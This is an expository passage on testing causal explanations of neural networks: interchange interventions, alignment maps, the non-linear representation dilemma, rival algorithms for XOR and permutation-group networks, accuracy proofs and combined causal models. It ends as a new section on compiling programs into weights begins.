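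Some departures are harmless. If a change lies in dimensions that the next layer ignores, that layer's output stays exactly the same. Grant and colleagues call other departures pernicious. A swap can activate a hidden pathway that gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason, as in the toy network, or change behaviour that the test doesn't measure. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the researcher's claim. A change that the next layer ignores can't mislead a researcher about that layer's output, but it can mislead them about individual neurons and weights.

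Distance from natural activations is therefore an unreliable warning sign. In the toy network, natural activations have the form (x, 0, x). The table shows three swaps from 7 into 3, and all three give the output the hypothesis predicts.

| Direction swapped | Activation after the swap | Output | Distance to the nearest natural activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (3, 0, 7) | 7 | 2.83 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (5, 2, 3) | 7 | 2.45 |
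| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (7, 0, 7) | 7 | 0 |

Swapping unit 3, which does carry the number, moves the activations further from the natural ones than the illusory swap does. This is harmless because the swap only creates a mismatch with unit 1, whose value nothing later in the network uses. Natural activations vary only along the third direction, so it is the only singular vector that the method of Prakash and colleagues would find here. Choosing among singular vectors therefore gives some protection against dormant directions, although activations in a real model usually vary at least slightly in every direction.

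Grant and colleagues propose adding a term to the training objective, the Counterfactual Latent loss, that keeps activations closer to natural ones after a swap. In the Alpaca setting, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. A modified version penalizes only the directions that are supposed to matter, so it would not penalize the swap of unit 3 in the toy network. In artificial tasks, this version made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They describe this as an initial step.

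Some swaps produce activations outside the normal range even if the hypothesis is true. In the price task, no price is both below the lower limit and above the upper one, but swapping the variable for the lower limit produces this combination when the base price is too high and the source price is too low. The algorithm still outputs "no" in this case. A network that stores both variables separately would have to process an activation that no prompt could produce, and its training doesn't guarantee how it will behave. A failure on such a pair is therefore weaker evidence against the algorithm than a failure on a pair whose combined values can occur in a real prompt.

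## Why an unrestricted mapping lets any algorithm pass

DAS allows only rotations of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that limit. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues allow any alignment map, meaning any reversible function that recodes a layer's activations before a swap and converts them back afterwards. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm that gives the same answers as a network can then pass every interchange intervention on it.

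### Two algorithms that pass on one tiny network

Suppose a network takes two bits, a and b, and outputs "yes" if both are 1. Hidden unit 1 holds 1 + 2a + b, which numbers the four possible inputs from 1 to 4. Unit 2 holds 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network outputs "yes" if unit 2 is above 0.5, and the output doesn't depend on unit 1.

Two algorithms give the same answers as this network. The copying algorithm stores whether a is 1, and answers "yes" if that is true and b is 1. The comparing algorithm stores whether a equals b, and answers "yes" if that is true and b is 1. After some swaps, their answers differ. For example, with (0, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, the copying algorithm's variable becomes false, so it answers "no". The comparing algorithm's variable becomes true because the source's two bits are equal, so it answers "yes".

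An alignment map can give input number n the code (n, n), where the first coordinate stores the algorithm's variable and the second stores everything else. A swap takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base, so the swap above produces the code (1, 2). No input has this code, so we can choose which activation it stands for. The table shows a choice that makes each algorithm pass.

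| Base | Source | Code after the swap | Activation chosen for the copying algorithm | Activation chosen for the comparing algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (12, 0): "no" | (12, 1): "yes" |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (32, 1): "yes" | (32, 0): "no" |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (42, 1): "yes" | (42, 1): "yes" |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 4) | (24, 0): "no" | (24, 0): "no" |

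For each of the 12 mixed codes, the map assigns the code's two digits to unit 1, which keeps the map reversible, and the answer that the algorithm predicts to unit 2. With this map, the network agrees with the copying algorithm on all 16 ordered pairs of inputs. With a second map, the same network agrees with the comparing algorithm on all 16 pairs.

No linear map can do this. For the copying algorithm, a swap from (1, 0) must change the answer for the base (0, 1) to "yes" but leave the answer for the base (0, 0) at "no". Unit 2 is 0 for all three inputs, and in unit 1 the source differs from the first base by 1 and from the second by 2. Under a linear map, the effect of a swap is proportional to this difference, so it is twice as large for the second base. If the first swap pushes unit 2 above 0.5, so does the second. A similar pair of swaps rules out the comparing algorithm.

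### The theorem and its assumptions

The general proof follows the same two steps, one layer at a time. The first step recodes the layer so that each coordinate on its own identifies the input it came from, which means that one coordinate is enough to read off the value of any variable. The second step assigns each mixed code to an activation from which the rest of the network produces the answer that the algorithm predicts. The proof needs five assumptions:

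| Assumption | What the proof uses it for |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all texts do | There are then always more unused activations than mixed codes |
| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | A coordinate can identify its input |
| From every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer | Every mixed code has a suitable activation to stand for |
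| The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer | The spare coordinate carries the information that the swap leaves alone |
| The network solves the task | Without a swap the recoding cancels out, so the network's ordinary answers have to be right already |

Sutter and colleagues consider all five assumptions reasonable for the networks people study. They prove that a transformer with random starting weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through the small trained networks in their experiments, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activation. The third assumption can fail for language models, because a model with a very large vocabulary may have tokens that it can never rank first, though this seems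 to be rare in practice.

The fourth assumption limits the result to algorithms that fit inside the network, and the fifth excludes algorithms whose outputs differ from the network's ordinary outputs. For the remaining algorithms, the result covers every possible input and swaps of several variables from several sources, so the alignment would pass any interchange intervention test.

The theorem excludes networks that can't do the task, but the construction still partly applies to them. The fifth assumption matters only when the network processes a natural activation. For a swap between two different inputs, the map can select an activation that gives the predicted answer even if the network never answers correctly by itself. A test made up of such swaps can therefore give an untrained network a high score.

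### Stronger maps on the equality task

A theorem that a map exists doesn't imply that gradient descent will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the hierarchical equality experiment from the first DAS study. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was right more than 99% of the time. They compared a map that used whole neurons, the rotation used in DAS, and a RevNet, a neural network built so that its input can be computed exactly from its output. They trained the maps on up to 1,280,000 swaps and measured IIA on new ones.

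Rotations reproduced the earlier pattern, in which the IIA for the two equality relations dropped sharply in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer of the network. A researcher who used only RevNets would have had no reason to think the network had merged the relations into an answer by the third layer.

When applied to networks with random weights, the most complex RevNet reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, as the best of five runs, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Simpler maps caught up as the network was trained.

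The exception was an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. To check whether this contradicted the theorem, Sutter and colleagues fitted a RevNet to only 1,000 swaps. It reached over 99% on those swaps, but with the full training set it never got above 55%, even on the swaps it had trained on. They concluded that the RevNet was too small to represent the required map. The map is also hard to learn because the trained network nearly erases the distinctions that this algorithm needs. In the third layer, the closest activations with the same answer were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for the closest ones with different answers.

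In their most direct experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained networks to run algorithms they had chosen. The task takes three pairs of objects, and the answer is true if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm stores whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match. The other stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. In a network trained to run the first algorithm in its second layer, using rotations as the map gave perfect IIA for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. In a network trained on the second algorithm, rotations gave perfect IIA for the second and about 65% for the first. With RevNets as the map, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, so the test could no longer distinguish the right algorithm from the wrong one.

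### Language models that never learned the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers also released copies saved during training. The task was to complete sentences about two people, as in the Mary and John example: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and the algorithm answers with the other person's name. Swapping in the variable's value from a sentence where the first person is the giver should change "Juana" to "Kristi".

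Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, swapping half of the dimensions in the middle layer. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with a RevNet as the map, the algorithm aligned with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect for every model with random weights. The two small models scored lower after full training than before it, possibly because late training had made their activations more uniform and the information in them harder to extract.

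Across training checkpoints of the largest model, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depended on the map. The model begins to learn the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet reached nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including step 0. RevNets with one or two layers reached it only as training progressed, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model.

These results did not hold in every training run. Of five further runs of the same model, one never learned the task, and another learned it but had a low IIA even with a RevNet. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the second failure came from poor training of the map. Training the map often made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly.

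An untrained transformer can score 100% because its activations still contain the words of the sentence in scrambled form. The map can recover the names and their order from these activations, compute the answer, and construct an activation that makes the model output it. The score then measures what the map has learned about the task.

### What a limit to linear maps assumes

If researchers allow every map, a perfect score gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses. If they allow only linear maps, an algorithm can fail the test, but this may be because the network doesn't implement it or because the network stores the algorithm's variables in a way that no linear map can separate. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to choose a point between the two extremes.

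The linear restriction has a reasonable motivation, since each layer begins by multiplying the activation by a matrix of weights, so a later layer can easily read information that lies along fixed directions. But networks also contain nonlinear steps and may not store everything this way. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols, storing each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Suppose the symbol A adds 1 along its direction when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second. The sequence "A A" then gives 1.1 along a single line, and a swap along that line replaces both symbols at once. A researcher using DAS to look for the variable "first symbol" would not find it, even though the network stores it.

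It is less clear that this happens in large language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large model realizes a causal variable nonlinearly. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix, but these shapes alone do not prevent DAS from working. A circle, for example, lies in a plane, so swapping both coordinates of that plane transfers the whole feature.

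The test cannot by itself show whether the model stores the variable linearly, because its result depends on whether we assume that it does. Sutter and colleagues considered one indirect argument for linear storage. During Pythia's training, the IIA with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the IIA with RevNets was high throughout. They say that they could not turn this intuition into a formal argument, and they note that rotations sometimes reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

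Limiting the maps does block the theorem, because its proof depends on complete freedom over where each mixed code goes. But requiring the maps to be linear is still a loose limit, as network B shows. In that network, unit 1 holds x₁ + x₂, and unit 2 holds the whole sum and alone sets the output. No alignment with whole units made it match the algorithm with S and W. A linear map can recode unit 2 as unit 2 minus unit 1. The base (1, 2, 3) then has the code (3, 3), and swapping in the first coordinate from (4, 5, 6) makes it (9, 3). To convert this back, the map adds the two numbers and puts 12 into unit 2, so the network returns 12, which is the algorithm's output after the same swap. The network matches the algorithm in this way for every pair of inputs, even though it never uses unit 1, because the addition takes place in the map. No rotation of the three units gives this result.

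*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps connect causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the hypothesized variable, and it reports experiments in which some linear maps do so. Maps that combine a rotation with a further linear step were more prone to these spurious pathways. In one task, such a map let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper recommends harder test tasks. It also recommends more expressive maps where simple ones fail, since the real variable might still be there in nonlinear form.

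The same problem came up years earlier in research on probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property itself instead of finding it in the network's representations. Besides the control with random labels, researchers proposed plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity, or measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors. None of these became the accepted solution. For alignment maps, the Pythia results suggest reporting the simplest map that reaches a given IIA, since the required complexity fell as the model learned the task. This would rank hypotheses but would not set a threshold for how simple the map must be to accept one.

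### Unseen inputs and random networks as controls

Another reply is that a genuine alignment should hold on inputs not used to train the map. The tiny network shows why this is attractive. Each of its 12 mixed codes has its own arbitrary entry, so ten of them would not be enough to work out the other two. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and the proof doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

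The strength of this reply depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones. The scores above already come from held-out swaps. In the equality task, the objects are random vectors, so the test objects were new, yet RevNets still reached 80% on random networks. In the Pythia task, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, no map they tried aligned the algorithm with the untrained model. On the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and rotations scored reasonably high. The untrained model's perfect score had therefore depended on testing with names used to train the map.

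This is good evidence that the trained model contributes something the random one doesn't, but it doesn't show that the model runs the hypothesized algorithm. In the task with three pairs of objects, both algorithms passed on new objects, though at least one of them incorrectly described how the network had been trained to work. Testing on held-out inputs also can't rule out the map in the theorem, because that map is correct on every input. It can only catch maps that were learned from a sample and fail on new inputs.

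Controls on random networks, like those run for DAS, have a similar scope. Such a control would have caught the problem in the Pythia experiment, because the untrained model also scored 100%. A large gap between the trained and untrained scores shows that the result depends on training, but the trained network could still be running a different algorithm. The gap also doesn't address the theorem, which concerns networks that solve the task. A control closer to the theorem would compare the hypothesis with a rival algorithm on the same trained network, with the same class of maps and the same amount of training.

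### Whether everything implements everything

Philosophers had already found this problem in theories of physical computation. Under a simple theory, a physical system implements a computation if its states can be paired with the computation's states so that each step in one matches a step in the other. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this theory makes implementation trivial, and John Searle made a related argument in 1992. For example, a rock that passes through three distinct states as it warms up can be paired, in order, with any program that passes through three states, because the theory doesn't restrict the pairing.

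David Chalmers responded in 1996 with stricter conditions for implementing a computation. The system must divide into parts that match the components of the computation's state, and those parts must affect one another as the components do, so a rock doesn't qualify merely by passing through a sequence of states. The conditions also cover what would have happened in other circumstances. Many philosophers thought conditions of this kind were enough to avoid the problem.

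Interchange interventions test such conditions by changing one part and checking the effect on the rest. Geiger and colleagues therefore read the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, a connection that Sutter and colleagues don't draw. Matching causes and effects isn't enough if we can freely choose what counts as a part.

They accept the theorem. On their account, a system implements an algorithm relative to a class of allowed recodings, and they are willing to allow even the class of all recodings. They do so because a recoding always lets a researcher control the system by setting one variable and leaving the others alone. But an algorithm that a network implements in this weak sense may explain nothing about the network. Their example is a circuit much like network B, which computes the final answer to the equality task in one step and copies it to the output.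 Under a suitable recoding it implements the two-step algorithm, but most people would still deny that it solves the task that way.

This is the only reply that accepts the theorem in full, but it makes "implements" a weak word. The control it guarantees also comes partly from the map. In the tiny network, filling in the 12 entries requires computing the algorithm's answers first. Geiger and colleagues add that the required maps are very hard to find and that even RevNets could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but RevNets found nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms with little difficulty.

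They ask that the network implement the proposed algorithm and that the algorithm predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. Such predictions matter because researchers see only a small sample of what a model does, they want to know how it will change with further training, and most tasks have no precise boundary. A map full of arbitrary entries doesn't help with this, whereas an algorithm that the network itself runs should carry over to new cases. For example, a model that compares a price with two limits should do so whether the price is in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. They cite experiments by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on such variants, where other prediction methods can fail. They expect the appropriate limits on maps to differ between kinds of system and task, so a researcher would have to justify each choice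 by showing that it predicts well.

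## Different algorithms that fit the same network

Even if researchers agree on one kind of alignment map, several algorithms may pass the tests on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when each variable must correspond to whole neurons, so that a match can't come from a flexible map. They used networks small enough to try almost every candidate explanation.

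### Counting the explanations of a small network

Their main example is a network they trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Many combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, so they used the two strategies that researchers use on larger networks to find which gates this network combines and which neurons compute them.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret its neurons. A circuit here is a set of neurons and connections that still computes XOR after the researcher deletes everything else. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates whose values were consistent with the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

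The other strategy is to hypothesize an algorithm first and then look for where the network stores each of its variables, as researchers do with DAS. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on this network and accepted only alignments with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such alignments, at least one for each algorithm.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers of interpretations and perfect alignments, but only up to four gates.

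These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on a second XOR network and listed the four that had perfect alignments. One stores "A or B" and "not both A and B", and answers true if the two stored values are true. Another stores "neither A nor B" and "both A and B", and answers true if the two stored values are false. Each variable is the negation of a variable in the other formula, so the two formulas predict the same output after every possible swap. The remaining two formulas are also negated copies of each other. They compute XOR in the same way as the first two, then check "A or B" again. The four formulas therefore amount to two algorithms that differ only in this redundant check.

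The interpretations from the locate-first search differ more, but an experiment could resolve the difference. In one circuit of the second network, two interpretations differ only in how the output uses neurons U and V. In both, U is on when the two inputs are equal, and V is on unless both inputs are 1.

| Inputs | U | V | Output if it is "not U" | Output if it is "V and not U" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
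| 0, 0 | on | on | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | off | on | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | on | off | 0 | 0 |
| None | off | off | 1 | 0 |

The interpretations differ only when U and V are both off. No ordinary input causes this, but an interchange intervention can. If the base input is (0, 1) and V takes its activation from (1, 1), one interpretation predicts 1 and the other predicts 0, so at least one must fail. The locate-first search never makes such swaps because it only checks gates against activations that occur naturally.

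### Whether prediction and control are enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their results, which is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. DAS's developers made a similar argument when defending it against the charge that it produces illusions.

This reply works for the formulas that are negated copies of each other, since they make the same predictions and differ only in notation, but not for the two interpretations of U and V, which imply different ways to control the output. If the output is "not U", changing V does nothing. If it is "V and not U", turning V off can change it from 1 to 0. Judging the interpretations by prediction and control therefore requires changing V and checking the output, which eliminates one of them. So the pragmatic standard is more demanding than it sounds, and much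 of the ambiguity in the locate-first counts comes from not applying it.

Some ambiguity remains for researchers who want to know how the network works, or how it will behave after further training. Méloux and colleagues considered preferring the simplest circuit, but simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including parts it would otherwise leave out. They compare the competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same results.

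It is unclear how much of this applies to large models, where nobody can enumerate the candidates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They tested these circuits by deleting parts of the network and checking the output, which is the weaker of their two tests, so the count is weak evidence of how many algorithms would survive interchange interventions at that size.

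### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Researchers have also disagreed about which algorithm a real trained network uses. The network receives two permutations, or rearrangements of a fixed number of objects, and has to output the result of doing one after the other. Permutations form a group: any two can be combined into a third, one of them changes nothing, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Most of the work uses the 120 permutations of five objects, called S₅.

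The network has one hidden layer. Given permutations x and y, each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, then applies a ReLU, which keeps the sum if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. Each neuron's output then raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed an algorithm based on representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the matrix for the inverse of each candidate answer z. It scores z by the trace of this product (the sum of its diagonal entries), which is largest when z is the right answer because the product is then the identity matrix.

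Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, proposed a different algorithm for the same kind of network. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group, such as all permutations that leave object 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset, such as all permutations that send object 1 to position 5. On their account, a neuron's two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, so if the neuron fires, the answer can't be in that coset. Enough such neurons together rule out every wrong answer.

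### The accounts compared on three objects

The six permutations of three objects show how close these accounts are. We write each permutation as the positions it sends objects 1, 2 and 3 to, so 213 swaps the first two. Let x be 213 and y be 132. Doing y and then x sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, so the right answer is 231.

For the representation account, we place the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and we can write it as a 2 × 2 matrix. The trace of this matrix is 2 if nothing moves, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a rotation by a third of a turn. For the coset account, we count how many objects the candidate answer sends to the same place as the right answer.

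Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed an account that includes both. They found that the network uses sets of vectors, such as the three corners of the triangle, that the matrices of a representation permute among themselves. They call these ρ-sets, where ρ is the representation. The network measures each vector's position along one fixed direction.

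Suppose corners 1, 2 and 3 have positions 1, 0 and −1 along this direction. Each pair (i, j) has a neuron that tests whether the combined permutation sends j to i. The neuron takes the position of the corner that x sends to i, subtracts the position of the corner that y sends j to, and applies the ReLU. For j = 1 and i = 2, both corners are corner 1, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because 231 sends 1 to 2. For j = 2 and i = 2, x sends corner 1 to 2 and y sends 2 to corner 3, so the result is 1 − (−1) = 2. This neuron lowers the score of every answer that sends 2 to 2.

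The neurons for sending 2 to 1 and for sending 3 to 2 also fire, each with a value of 1. In Wu and colleagues' formula, an answer's score is 2 minus 1.5 times the total value of the neurons that count against it.

| Candidate answer | Trace (representations) | Shared destinations (cosets) | Score from the ρ-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 (correct) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 213 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 132 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
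| 321 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 123 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 312 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three accounts give the right answer. The trace and the number of shared destinations always differ by 1, so a network's scores can't show which of the two it computes. Stander and colleagues make this point more generally. Chughtai and colleagues had cited the match between the network's scores and the trace as evidence that the network uses representations, but counting cosets produces the same match.

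The accounts differ about what happens inside the network. Under the representation account, the hidden layer should contain the matrix of the combined permutation. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of this, except for the simplest nontrivial representation, which records only whether a permutation is odd or even. The results of Chughtai and colleagues hint at the same problem. In one network trained on S₅, representations accounted for 90% of the variance in the neurons, but the matrix of the combined permutation accounted for only 12%.

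Both groups had nevertheless described the weights correctly. Chughtai and colleagues observed that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices, and Stander and colleagues observed that they are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set. Their account also explains the previously puzzling fact that networks learn one representation of S₅ much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other, because their smallest ρ-sets have 5 and 10 vectors respectively.

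### Interventions that several accounts pass

Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks trained on S₅. They changed how each network computes instead of swapping in activations from another input.

| Change | Average accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exchange the numbers for x and y | 1% | 4.8 |
| Reverse the sign of both numbers | 100% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
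| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% | 22.4 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |

The last result is the most striking, because the network improves when its neurons compute an absolute value, which they never did in training. Stander and colleagues point out that the representation account doesn't predict this. The coset account does, because only a sum of exactly 0 identifies a coset. A ReLU neuron also outputs 0 for negative sums, so it fails to rule out some wrong answers. The absolute value corrects this because it is 0 only when the sum is 0.

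The ρ-set account predicts the same thing. In the three-object example, the three differences that affect any candidate answer add up to 0, so the negative differences that the ReLU removes have the same total size as the positive ones it keeps. Taking the absolute value instead counts both and doubles every score in the table. Doubling the scores roughly squares a very small loss, and the drop that Stander and colleagues measured is about that large. Reversing both signs swaps the positive and negative differences and leaves every score unchanged.

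These interventions are therefore evidence against an account that leaves out cancellation, but they can't distinguish the coset account from the ρ-set account. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that they knew the coset account couldn't describe, the results supported the same conclusion as before. They conclude that causal interventions might give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for one.

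### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues used a different test, following work by Gross and others. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, but a false explanation usually gives a useless minimum, such as 0%.

The program works in four steps:

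1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the idealized network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. Calculate from the weights how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of permutations for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

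A good explanation makes this faster than running the network on every input. In the example with three objects, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for every x and y, because the ρ-set score depends only on how a candidate differs from the right answer. One run of the idealized network therefore covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations in S₅. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair, and the advantage grows with the size of the group.

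Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. It guaranteed nothing for most of the others, and the researchers found out why in many of these cases. In some networks, the neurons didn't share one fixed direction, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Both contradict the ρ-set account, so the failed proofs led the researchers to gaps they would otherwise have missed. All of these networks had the properties that Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues had described.

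The same kind of program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't refute the account, because the account doesn't specify which numbers the neurons assign to the cosets, and the program had to assume the worst about everything left unspecified. Wu and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A high guarantee is strong evidence because it covers every input and doesn't depend on which interventions researchers chose to try, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found an efficient proof.

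The method may also fail to distinguish between rival explanations. It proves that the real network scores answers much as the idealized one does, and another description of the idealized network could give the same proof. The amount of computation is also a problem, since a threefold reduction for a one-layer network is far from making a proof about a language model feasible.

### What an IIA of 80% can mean

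An algorithm may also describe a network on some inputs but not others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret an alignment on which 70% of swaps succeed. The analysis could be mostly right or completely misleading.

Three imagined networks that add three digits show the difficulty. For each, we hypothesize that a certain location stores S = x₁ + x₂. We use ten test inputs, which give 90 ordered pairs of different inputs.

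- The network with an exception follows the algorithm on nine inputs. It has memorized the total for the tenth and doesn't use the location there.
- The network with two copies stores S in a second place as well, and uses the second copy whenever the two differ by only 1. Its test inputs have the sums 0 to 9.
- The network with an unused location computes the total elsewhere. Nine of its test inputs have S = 5, and the tenth has S = 2.

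For the first of these, we also use inputs with the sums 0 to 9. All three networks have an IIA of 80%.

| Network | Successful swaps | Largest group of inputs with no failed swap | Successes among swaps that should change the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an exception | 72 of 90 | 9 | 72 of 90 |
| With two copies | 72 of 90 | 5 | 72 of 90 |
| With an unused location | 72 of 90 | 9 | 0 of 18 |

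In the network with an exception, the algorithm is right on 90% of the inputs. The IIA is lower, about 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.8, because the base and source of a swap must both be among those inputs. In the network with two copies, the algorithm leaves out something that is present on every input, and the score depends on the test set. If all the inputs had a sum of 4 or 5, every swap that should change the output would fail. In the network with an unused location, the algorithm is wrong on every input, and the swaps succeed only because nine inputs have the same sum.

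As with hierarchical equality, a researcher can identify the unused location by scoring only the swaps that should change the output. To tell the other two networks apart, the researcher can check whether the failures involve the same few inputs or are spread across all of them. If 20% of the pairs from 1,000 inputs failed at random, the largest group without any failure would contain only a few dozen inputs. If they failed because a single algorithm held on only part of the data, that group could contain almost 900. The researcher should then test the group on new swaps.

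### Combining several simple algorithms

When one algorithm doesn't fit a network on some inputs, another may. Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several simple algorithms into one that uses different algorithms for different inputs. For example, when adding X, Y and Z, a network might add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and otherwise compute the total in one step. The intermediate variable would then be 2 + 5 = 7 on the input (2, 5, 9) and 2 + 9 = 11 on (5, 2, 9).

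The one-step algorithm passes every swap but doesn't explain anything, because its only variable is the answer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model. They define the strength of a combined algorithm as the share of inputs it assigns to models other than the trivial one, and its faithfulness as its IIA. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to one of the other models gives full strength but usually lower faithfulness.

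To find a good division, they relax the graph search from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which they consider too rigid because a single failed swap rules out a group. They choose a minimum IIA and draw one graph of the inputs for each simple algorithm. The connection between two inputs has a weight of 1 if the swaps in both directions succeed, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, they add inputs to a group, starting with the best-connected, while the average weight stays above the minimum. They assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat the search on the rest.

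One experiment used GPT-2 Small after it was trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. Distributed alignment search found the three numbers stored separately up to layer 4, and only their total at layer 11. In the layers between, every algorithm except the trivial one was partly accurate. Among the algorithms that add two numbers first, the one that starts with X + Y was the most accurate, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. In layer 7, combined algorithms covered more inputs than single ones when the minimum interchange intervention accuracy was set at 90% or higher, but not when it was set at 80%.

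A second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. At a minimum IIA of 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs. One combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%.

Part of this gain is built into the method. The search starts with the group that the best single algorithm would have covered, so a combination can't cover less than its best member. The 75% also needs a baseline, because two locations that the network doesn't use could reach it. One algorithm has a variable that records whether the expression negates X. For 32 of the 64 inputs, the other half of the expression already settles the answer, so swaps of this variable among them succeed even if the network ignores the location. Of the remaining 32 inputs, 16 share the same value of the next algorithm's variable, so swaps among those also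 succeed whether or not the network uses the location. Together, the two unused locations could cover 48 of 64 inputs, or 75%. They couldn't reach 88%, so that combination is better evidence that GPT-2 uses the variables.

The search also returns a list of inputs for each algorithm, but no rule for the division. In these two tasks the lists cover every possible input, so there are no new inputs to predict. For a language model, a researcher would need a rule like "X is at most 3" to know which algorithm applies to a new input, and could then test the rule on inputs not used to choose it.

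## Testing the tests on networks whose algorithm is known

Scheurer and colleagues checked causal scrubbing on small graphs whose algorithm they knew. Other researchers have built whole transformers that run a chosen algorithm, by writing the weights directly or training the network to follow the algorithm.

### Compiling a program into weights

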